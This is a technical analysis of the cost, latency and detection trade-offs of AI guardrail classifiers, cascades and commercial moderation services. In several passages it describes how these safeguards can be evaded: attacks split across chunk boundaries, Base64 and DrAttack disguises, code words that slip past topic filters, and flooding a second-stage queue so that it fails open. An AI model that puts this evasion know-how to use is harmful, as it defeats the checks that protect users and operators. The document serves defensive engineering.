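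Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends the smaller one for English text on limited hardware, although it stops slightly fewer attacks. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* advertises a 75% reduction in latency and compute compared with larger models. The compute reduction roughly matches the difference in parameter count between the two versions.

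By the operation count used earlier, checking a 1,500-token prompt with the 86-million-parameter version would add less than 0.1% to the compute of a 100B protected model, while an 8B guard would add 6%. The difference in list prices is much smaller. Groq charges $0.03 per million tokens for the 22M version, so checking the prompt costs 0.0045 cents. Llama Guard 4 has more than 500 times as many parameters, but checking the same prompt with it costs 0.03 cents, only about seven times as much.

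The Prompt Guard classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Prompt Guard* advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the parts in parallel. With enough hardware, splitting adds little delay, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. If each part has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a 1,500-token prompt split into three parts has about a 3% chance. A prompt of 19,323 tokens, the average in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic, needs 38 parts and has about a 32% chance. An attack can also fall across the boundary between two parts. Overlapping the parts reduces that risk but requires more computation.

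Prompt Guard also checks only for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the model reads, and not for harmful subjects in general. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 checks for a list of hazards, but its F1 on jailbreaks was zero in tests by Majhi and colleagues, because most of the prompts tried to change the model's behaviour without naming anything on that list. An operator who replaces Llama Guard with Prompt Guard therefore saves compute partly by no longer checking for harmful subjects in general.

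A small encoder's results can depend heavily on its threshold and its input. The original Prompt Guard took 14.4 milliseconds in the same tests and caught 99% of familiar attacks, but it also flagged 95% of harmless prompts. When the text was disguised, it caught under 5% of attacks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a changed tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) meant to resist inserted spaces and broken-up words.

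A developer can compress a large model instead of training a small one. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters that have little effect. Majhi and colleagues cite a quantised and pruned version of Llama Guard that runs in real time on a phone's CPU.

Quantisation reduces a guard's memory use more than its latency. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks an 8B guard from 16 GB to 4 GB and cuts the time an H100 needs to read it from about 4.8 milliseconds to 1.2. But a guard with a short verdict spends most of its time in prefill, which is limited by arithmetic. In the earlier estimate, prefill of 500 tokens took about 16 milliseconds. If the GPU still does the arithmetic in 16 bits, a check with two further decode steps falls only from about 26 milliseconds to 18. Pruning can reduce both memory use and arithmetic. Either method can change the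 guard's scores, so the developer has to test detection and reset the threshold after compression.

### The slowest requests at Reflex-Guard

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, paired a 33-million-parameter embedding model with seven different classifiers and timed them on an NVIDIA T4, an older and cheaper GPU. The embedding took 35.27 milliseconds and the logistic regression another 2.7, for a total of 37.97. When the researchers timed 100 complete requests, the results were less favourable:

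| Classifier | Sum of components | Median | Mean | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.97 ms | 40.85 ms | 53.17 ms | 325.80 ms |
| LightGBM | 37.59 ms | 41.71 ms | 54.88 ms | 284.73 ms |

The median is close to the sum of the components, so the typical request took about as long as expected. The mean is 12 milliseconds higher because a few requests took far longer. One request of 326 milliseconds would raise the mean of 100 requests by only about 3 milliseconds, so several must have been slow. The researchers attribute the extra time to data conversion, uneven GPU scheduling and the software's memory clean-up.

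With 100 requests, P99 depends on the slowest one or two, so the exact figure could easily change in another run. Even the mean varies within the paper, with another table giving 48.92 milliseconds for the same classifier. The presence of a long tail matters more than its exact length, because an operator with a 200-millisecond limit on time to first token (TTFT) would have an average well below the limit and still miss it on some requests. If an agent runs one such check before each of 30 steps, and slow checks occur independently, 26% of runs will include at least one delay from the slowest 1%. Running the check in parallel with a model that takes a second to start responding would hide even a 326-millisecond delay.

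The embedding model accounts for most of the normal delay, but very little of that can be computation, because a T4 can read 33 million parameters in well under a millisecond. The rest is probably software overhead, such as starting many small GPU operations, which also slowed the activation detectors. This is why a tiny model on a T4 can take longer than the 12B Llama Guard 4 took on an H100 in FutureAGI's test, where the median was 28 milliseconds. The small model's advantage is that it needs much cheaper hardware.

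Logistic regression had an F1 of 94.2 and flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. All the harmless prompts came from one collection and the harmful training prompts from another, so the classifiers may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. For attacks written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, decoding the prompts before classification took less than 0.1 milliseconds and raised detection from 7% to 100%.

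At its normal threshold of 0.25, the best classifier missed all 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request in a harmless-looking structure. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches all 60 without false alarms. But they also report that most of the scores lie between 0.019 and 0.023, too low for that threshold to catch, so the result needs checking.

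### COGNIT-Guard's 14 milliseconds and 42 milliseconds

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built a two-stage cascade for Chinese questions about law and regulation. These questions often contain alarming words for legitimate reasons, as when someone asks whether an act is a crime. Before it was trained on this material, the second-stage model flagged 35.7% of the harmless questions.

The first stage combines word statistics with decision trees on a CPU. If its confidence is below a threshold θ, the question goes to an encoder with 322 million parameters on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural networks. The method for choosing θ minimises

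(share of wrong decisions) + γ × (share of questions that are harmless but flagged),

with γ greater than 1, while keeping average latency below a set limit. A false positive therefore counts for more than twice as much as a missed violation. The limit applies only to latency, so the formula discourages false positives without capping them.

An offline calculation gave an average of 14.27 milliseconds, but the live cascade took 41.63. The offline figure omits the time needed to calculate word statistics, which reduces the first stage from 38.91 to 10.50 milliseconds. It also counts only the NPU time for escalated questions, although they pass through the first stage too. Counting both stages for these questions would raise the offline average to about 17.8 milliseconds.

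In the live system, 123 of 130 questions stopped at the CPU after an average of 38.91 milliseconds. The other seven needed another 28.80 milliseconds to reach the NPU and 21.77 to run there, or 89.48 in total. The average follows the cascade formula:

38.91 + 0.0538 × (28.80 + 21.77) ≈ 41.63 ms.

The encoder alone takes 21.77 milliseconds, about half as long as the cascade. If an NPU-only service also needed 28.80 milliseconds to deliver each question, it would take 50.57 milliseconds in total, 9 more than the cascade. Shortening that delivery time might therefore help more than improving the classifiers.

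The two tests also used different thresholds. The offline test escalated 33.7% of questions and the live test escalated 5.4%. At the offline rate, the live system would average 56 milliseconds, above the 50 milliseconds Chen gives as a typical limit. Its average would reach that limit at an escalation rate of about 22%.

The live cascade made one error in 130 and flagged none of the 48 harmless questions. With so few harmless questions, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 7%. In the larger offline test, the live system's threshold produced a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The trained encoder alone flagged 1 of 238 harmless questions, compared with 14 for the CPU classifier.

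Those low rates apply to legal questions. On a general Chinese safety test, the best version of the encoder was right 65% of the time and flagged 20% of harmless items. Its training data included some general safety examples. Without them, the encoder was right 57% of the time, down from 60% before any training on legal questions.

### Filtering by topic or by suspicion

The cascades above escalate prompts that look suspicious or that the first stage is unsure about. OpenAI's biology safeguard instead escalates by topic, so its reasoning model reviews everything that a small classifier identifies as biology.

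OpenAI used this kind of protection for ChatGPT agent, the first model it rated as High capability for biological risk. The company's statement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, lists "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" among the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

A small classifier should make fewer mistakes when judging topic than when judging intent, because topic is easier to identify. An attacker who invents an innocent reason for asking about a virus may get past a suspicion filter, but the text is still about biology. To get past a topic filter, the attacker has to hide the subject, for example with code words such as the "food flavorings" that Anthropic's attackers used. The reasoning model can't catch anything the topic filter misses, and it makes mistakes of its own. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that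 OpenAI's monitor scored 84% on one test set.

The disadvantage of a topic filter is that it escalates every harmless question on the subject. Suppose a reasoning guard would add 30% to costs if it checked everything, as in the earlier Haiku example. If 2% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, a topic filter reduces the added cost to 0.6%, plus the small cost of the filter. A suspicion filter that escalates a tenth as much reduces it to 0.06%. On a service for biologists where 70% of questions concern biology, the added cost with the topic filter is still 21%.

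The share of traffic that a cascade escalates depends as much on the filter's topic as on the type of service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. A filter for security topics could escalate a large share of a coding assistant's traffic, since ordinary programmers also discuss passwords, permissions and bugs.

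The overhead of up to 19% cited earlier for OpenAI's safety reasoning, which covers several domains, suggests that this can happen in practice. If each review added as much overhead as in the Haiku example, the reasoning model would have to check almost two-thirds of traffic to reach 19%. Either it checked much of the traffic in those launches, or each review added considerably more overhead.

### When more traffic reaches the second stage

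At the prices from Majhi and colleagues, the saving can disappear quickly. The table assumes that LightGBM checks every prompt and Mamba checks the escalated ones. It compares the total cost, excluding the pattern list, with $6.80 per million for Mamba alone.

| Prompts | Escalation rate | Cost per million | Compared with Mamba alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar jailbreaks | 1.9% | $2.90 | 57% cheaper |
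| Unfamiliar jailbreaks | 20.3% | $4.15 | 39% cheaper |
| Toxic comments | 99.5% | $9.54 | 40% more expensive |

The researchers give $3.58 for the unfamiliar jailbreaks, but that figure charges escalated prompts only for Mamba, even though LightGBM has already checked them.

The 99.5% comes from an uncertainty range that was too wide. For toxic comments, LightGBM's best cutoff was 0.15, and the cascade treated every score within 0.15 of it as uncertain. That range, from 0 to 0.30, included almost all the harmless comments. A range of 0.10 to 0.20 would have escalated only the borderline comments. An operator who adds a category to an existing cascade should therefore check the escalation rate first.

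The cascade from LightGBM to Mamba stops saving money when the escalation rate reaches 59%, because LightGBM costs 41% as much as Mamba. With the $0.17 SVM as the first stage, the limit would be about 97%. A very cheap first stage makes the saving much less sensitive to changes in traffic.

Deliberate flooding can overload the second stage long before the average overhead rises much. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests per second, and its first stage escalates 2% of them to an 8B guard that would add 14% overhead if it checked every request. The guard then receives 20 requests per second and runs on one accelerator that can handle 50.

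An attacker then sends another 200 requests per second, written to look suspicious, and the first stage escalates 95% of them. Total traffic grows by only a fifth, but the guard's load grows more than tenfold, to 210 requests per second. The escalation rate rises from 2% to 17.5%, and the guard's overhead rises from 0.3% to about 2.5%. That is still far below 14%, so the cascade appears to be working well.

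The accelerator, however, falls behind by 160 requests every second. After one minute, 9,600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than three minutes. Users whose harmless requests the first stage escalates by mistake wait in the same queue. The operator would need five accelerators to keep up, and four of them would normally be idle.

An attacker can fill the second stage's queue without a working jailbreak, using only prompts that the first stage flags. If the system lets requests through unchecked when the queue is full, the attacker can then send a real jailbreak. If it blocks them, it also blocks every harmless request that the first stage flags. Limiting how many escalations each account can cause per minute protects the queue without changing the classifier, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

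A shift towards unfamiliar attacks can be harder to notice than a flood, because the first stage may pass them with high confidence, leaving the escalation rate almost unchanged. The operator can look for such misses by also sending a random 1% of passed requests to the second stage. With the 8B guard, this would add about 0.14 percentage points to the overhead.

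## What do commercial guardrail services add in delay and price?

Google's guardrail service costs about $200 for a million exchanges of 1,500 prompt tokens and 500 answer tokens, while Amazon's basic content filters cost $1,200 for the same traffic. The Amazon filters add about 5% to the bill for an expensive model, but they can cost more than a cheap model. The delay is harder to determine because Amazon's and Microsoft's guides explain when the checks run but not how long they take.

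### What a developer buys

Some checks are built into the platform that hosts the protected model, so the developer sends one request and gets back a checked answer. Others are separate services that the application calls over the network, and these work with models hosted anywhere. Amazon and Microsoft sell both kinds. Amazon's Bedrock platform can apply a guardrail during a model call, and according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, a separate interface called ApplyGuardrail also checks text for models from OpenAI and Google. Microsoft uses its Content Safety service for the filter inside Azure OpenAI and also sells it separately.

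| Service | What it checks for | Streamed answers | Billing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Harmful content, prompt attacks, forbidden topics and words, personal data, unsupported claims | Held back by default, or released first | 1,000 characters, per filter |
| Azure's content filters | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; optionally jailbreaks, copied text and code | Held back by default, or released first | 1,000 characters, when bought separately |
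| Google Model Armor | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data, malware, unsafe links | Not described on the product page | Token |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Harmful text and images | The developer collects the text and sends it | Free |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Whatever the developer configures | Depends on the configuration | Free software; the models it calls cost extra |

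NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit that the developer runs, so its delay and price depend mostly on the models behind it. A developer can have the toolkit use the protected model to check whether a text is safe. At the Claude Opus 4.6 prices quoted earlier, a check that reads 3,500 tokens would add 1.75 cents to a 2-cent exchange, an overhead of almost 90%. A small guard model would add far less.

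The services in the table don't check for the same things, and a single service can examine less text than a developer expects. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* guide describes harm filters that examine only the latest user message, so they may miss a request spread over several messages. In that version, developers must also tag any documents in the prompt if they want the filter to look for hidden instructions there.

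### Network, queue, classifier, retry

The delay from a hosted check has four parts:

D = network travel + queueing + classification + retries.

Distance sets a minimum for the network delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds, and one across 6,000 kilometres of ocean takes at least 60. Opening a new encrypted connection normally needs two more round trips before the request is sent, so the first call across the ocean takes at least 180 milliseconds. By comparison, Uber's self-hosted guard typically returned a verdict in about 20 milliseconds. An application that keeps its connections open and calls a service in its own region avoids most of this delay. A check built into the model's platform can avoid it too, if the platform runs the check close to the model.

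Queueing delays are harder for a customer to predict on a commercial service than on private hardware, because other customers share the service. Providers also limit how much text each customer can send per second, and an application that exceeds the limit has to wait and try again.

Long prompts may need several requests. Azure's text interface accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, according to guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department. At about four characters per token, a 1,500-token prompt fits in one request. The average prompt in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic, at about 77,000 characters, would need eight. The application can send them in parallel, but then has to wait for the slowest.

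Retries add a long delay to a few requests. Suppose a check normally takes 100 milliseconds, and the application gives up after 500 milliseconds and tries again. If 1% of calls time out and every retry succeeds in the normal time, the average rises only to 105 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred takes 600 milliseconds.

When four such checks run in series, a request normally waits 400 milliseconds, but 3.9% of requests hit at least one time-out and wait 900 milliseconds or more. Running the checks in parallel cuts the normal wait by three quarters, to 100 milliseconds. The same 3.9% of requests still hit a time-out and wait 600 milliseconds, which is only a third less than the wait with one time-out in series.

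According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock runs its checks on the prompt in parallel. A second filter should therefore add little delay, though it costs as much as it would alone. If a filter blocks the prompt, Bedrock discards the model's inference and doesn't charge for it. "Discards" could mean that the model starts while the check is still running, which would hide the delay of a fast check, or that Bedrock never starts the model. Only measuring the delay with and without the guardrail would show which is correct.

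Azure runs both the prompt and the answer through several classification models, but Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* doesn't specify whether these run in parallel. That guide, Amazon's guide and Google Cloud's *Model Armor* product page give no latency figures. Model Armor combines fixed rules, machine-learning models and reasoning models. If the reasoning models write out their reasoning, the texts they handle could take much longer than the rest, so an average would understate the delay from the slowest checks.

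An operator measuring a service's delay should test from the region where the application runs, at the expected load and with prompts of realistic length, and should record P99 as well as the median. The results can go out of date. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its filters, which could change detection, false positives or delay even if the customer's settings stay the same, and it advises customers to keep testing.

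### Streaming in chunks of 50 or 1,000 characters

Both Bedrock and Azure hold back streamed text by default until they have checked it. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular developer toolkit AI SDK, describes the effect as slow streaming in big chunks. Some users reported fixing it by switching to Azure's asynchronous filter, which releases text before checking it. The page shows that users notice the delay but doesn't say how long it is.

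Microsoft's *Content streaming* claims zero latency for the asynchronous filter and promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of a violation. That is about 250 tokens, or 12.5 seconds at 50 milliseconds per token. Half of a 500-token answer could appear between the violation and the signal. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the stop signal arrives with a check that covers 991 characters of the answer.

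Microsoft recommends this mode only for applications that can remove text after displaying it. Customers also need permission to change the filter settings, and Microsoft's copyright protection may not cover material that the filter flags late. AWS warns that Bedrock's asynchronous mode can't mask personal data, so an application that relies on masking has to accept the delay.

Developers can set how often the guardrail runs for Bedrock's agents. The default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens. At 50 milliseconds per token, each chunk takes about 0.6 seconds to fill. A 2,000-character answer needs 40 guardrail calls. If each call takes 100 milliseconds and the agent keeps writing during the checks, the user waits only for the first chunk to fill and for one check. If the agent stops for every call, the checks add 4 seconds to the answer.

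Short chunks could also make the answer check far more expensive. AWS bills any text of up to 1,000 characters as one unit, but its price list doesn't specify whether each streaming call is rounded up separately. If it is, checking that answer takes 40 units instead of 2, and one filter would cost $6,000 instead of $300 for a million answers. A developer can find out by comparing the bill for a few thousand requests at two different intervals.

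Software between the application and the service can prevent streaming. Bifrost, a gateway that forwards requests to models and guardrails, collects the whole answer before sending it to Bedrock's filters. In the running example, the user would wait 26 seconds plus the duration of the check to see the first word, compared with about 1 second without a check.

### A million exchanges on Bedrock

At four characters per token, a 1,500-token prompt has 6,000 characters and a 500-token answer has 2,000. Amazon's billing unit is a "text unit" of up to 1,000 characters, so each exchange takes 8 units and a million exchanges take 8 million. The prices in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* give these monthly costs:

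- Content filters, at $0.15 per 1,000 units, cost $1,200.
- Denied topics, which block subjects the operator chooses, have the same price and cost another $1,200.
- Filters for personal data, at $0.10 per 1,000 units, cost $800.
- Word lists and text patterns are free.

The next table compares the cost of the content filters alone, and of all three paid filters together, with the cost of the protected model. Model prices are Bedrock's standard rates in US regions, without discounts for cached text.

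| Protected model | Model's monthly bill | Content filters only, $1,200 | Three filters, $3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $24,750 | 4.8% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $12,000 | 10% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $1,855 | 65% | 173% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $990 | 121% | 323% |

The filters' price doesn't depend on the model, so they make up a larger share of the total as models get cheaper. An operator who switches from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.6 Luna and keeps all three filters pays $4,190 instead of $15,200, and more than three-quarters of that $4,190 is for the filters.

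Rounding up to whole units raises the cost. Amazon's own example is a support chatbot with 200-character questions and 1,500-character answers. Amazon counts one unit for each question and two for each answer, so the customer pays for 3,000 characters per exchange but sends only 1,700. With longer texts of varying length, rounding adds about half a unit per text on average. The million exchanges above would therefore use about 9 million units, or $1,350 for the content filters.

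Caching widens the gap for long conversations. Bedrock charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-5.6 Sol, but lists no similar discount for text that a guardrail has already checked. In the earlier example of a 30-step agent run, a guard without a cache processed 975,000 tokens. Checking the same text with one Bedrock filter would cost about 59 cents.

A newer interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, lets developers buy the parts of the content filter separately, at $0.07 per 1,000 units for harmful content and $0.08 for prompt attacks. A developer who checks both prompts and answers for harmful content, but only prompts for attacks, would pay $1,040 instead of $1,200. The saving is small because prompts, which still get both checks, make up three-quarters of the text.

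### The same traffic on other services

The bills for other services differ more than the services' descriptions would suggest:

| Service | Price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free | $0 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens, after 2 million free | $200 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hosted on Bedrock | $0.07 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million output tokens | $342 |
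| Bedrock content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $1,200 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $3,040 |

Model Armor would add 6.7% to the $3,000 bill for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists an introductory price for that model until the end of 2026. When the model's price doubles in January 2027, the same Model Armor charge will add 3.3%.

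The figure for gpt-oss-safeguard assumes that it reads 3,500 tokens and writes 483 tokens of reasoning per exchange, as in the earlier examples. It leaves out the policy that the developer has to send with each check. A 1,000-token policy would add $140 to the monthly bill, but the total would still be less than half the cost of Bedrock's content filters. The developer would also have to write and test the policy.

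The Azure price comes from a guide to Azure costs by Turbo360, a software vendor. The guide lists the same rate for every text feature, including the detection of jailbreaks and copied text. Microsoft confirms the billing unit, a text record of up to 1,000 characters, and offers 5,000 free records a month, enough for 625 exchanges of this length.

These prices have fallen. Microsoft launched the service at $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). Amazon's content filters must also have cost $0.75 per 1,000 units before Amazon cut their price by 80% (AWS, 2024, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*). At that price, filtering the million exchanges would cost $6,000, half of what Claude Sonnet 5 costs for them. Prices still vary by location, and Amazon charges about €0.26 per 1,000 units in its separate European cloud.

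The price lists don't include detection or false-positive rates. A service that costs six times as much as another may catch more attacks or have a higher margin, and an operator can find out only by running the same test prompts through both.

False positives waste little money, but they leave users without an answer, which is a much bigger problem. If Bedrock blocks the prompt, the customer pays only for the prompt check, but if it blocks the answer, the customer pays for the model and both checks. Azure charges for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. If the content filters wrongly blocked 1% of a million Claude Sonnet 5 answers, 10,000 users would get no answer and the wasted spending would be about $132, or $264 if every user tried again and was blocked again.

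### When the check doesn't respond

All hosted checks sometimes fail or take too long. The operator then has to choose whether to let the text through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Azure's built-in filter fails open. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes and returns the status code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error message where the filter's results would normally be, so an application that checks only the status code would display the unchecked answer as if it had passed. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. A developer who wants to fail closed has to discard the answer when the error appears, after the model has already generated it.

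Amazon's guide covers cases where a guardrail blocks or passes text, but not cases where the guardrail fails to respond. When an application calls a separate service, the developer decides what happens if that service doesn't respond. A gateway such as the one in WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* lets the developer choose this behavior separately for requests and responses.

The length of the time-out matters as much as the policy on failed checks. If an application stops waiting at the service's P99 latency, 1% of checks fail even when the service is working normally. If the application checks both the prompt and the answer, and the delays are independent, about 2% of exchanges are missing at least one verdict. An application that fails closed would refuse all of these exchanges. That refusal rate is about forty times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's production classifiers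 would have refused in its live test. With a longer time-out, the application would refuse fewer users but keep more of them waiting.

An attacker who can slow the guardrail service down does damage whether the system fails open or closed, as with a flooded cascade. Allowing requests that the service hasn't checked in time lets a jailbreak through, while rejecting them blocks ordinary users.

A failed prompt check and a failed answer check don't need the same policy. If the prompt check fails in a simple chatbot, letting the prompt through is often reasonable because the answer check can still catch harmful text. No other check follows the answer check, so its failure is a good reason to block the answer. An agent may act before it writes any answer, so the system should hold each action until a check succeeds.

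A small local classifier can take over when the hosted service fails. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 takes up about 140 MB at two bytes per parameter, so keeping it loaded uses very little memory. That figure includes the vocabulary table, which the "22M" in the classifier's name leaves out. However, it detects only jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a plainly worded harmful request would still reach the language model.
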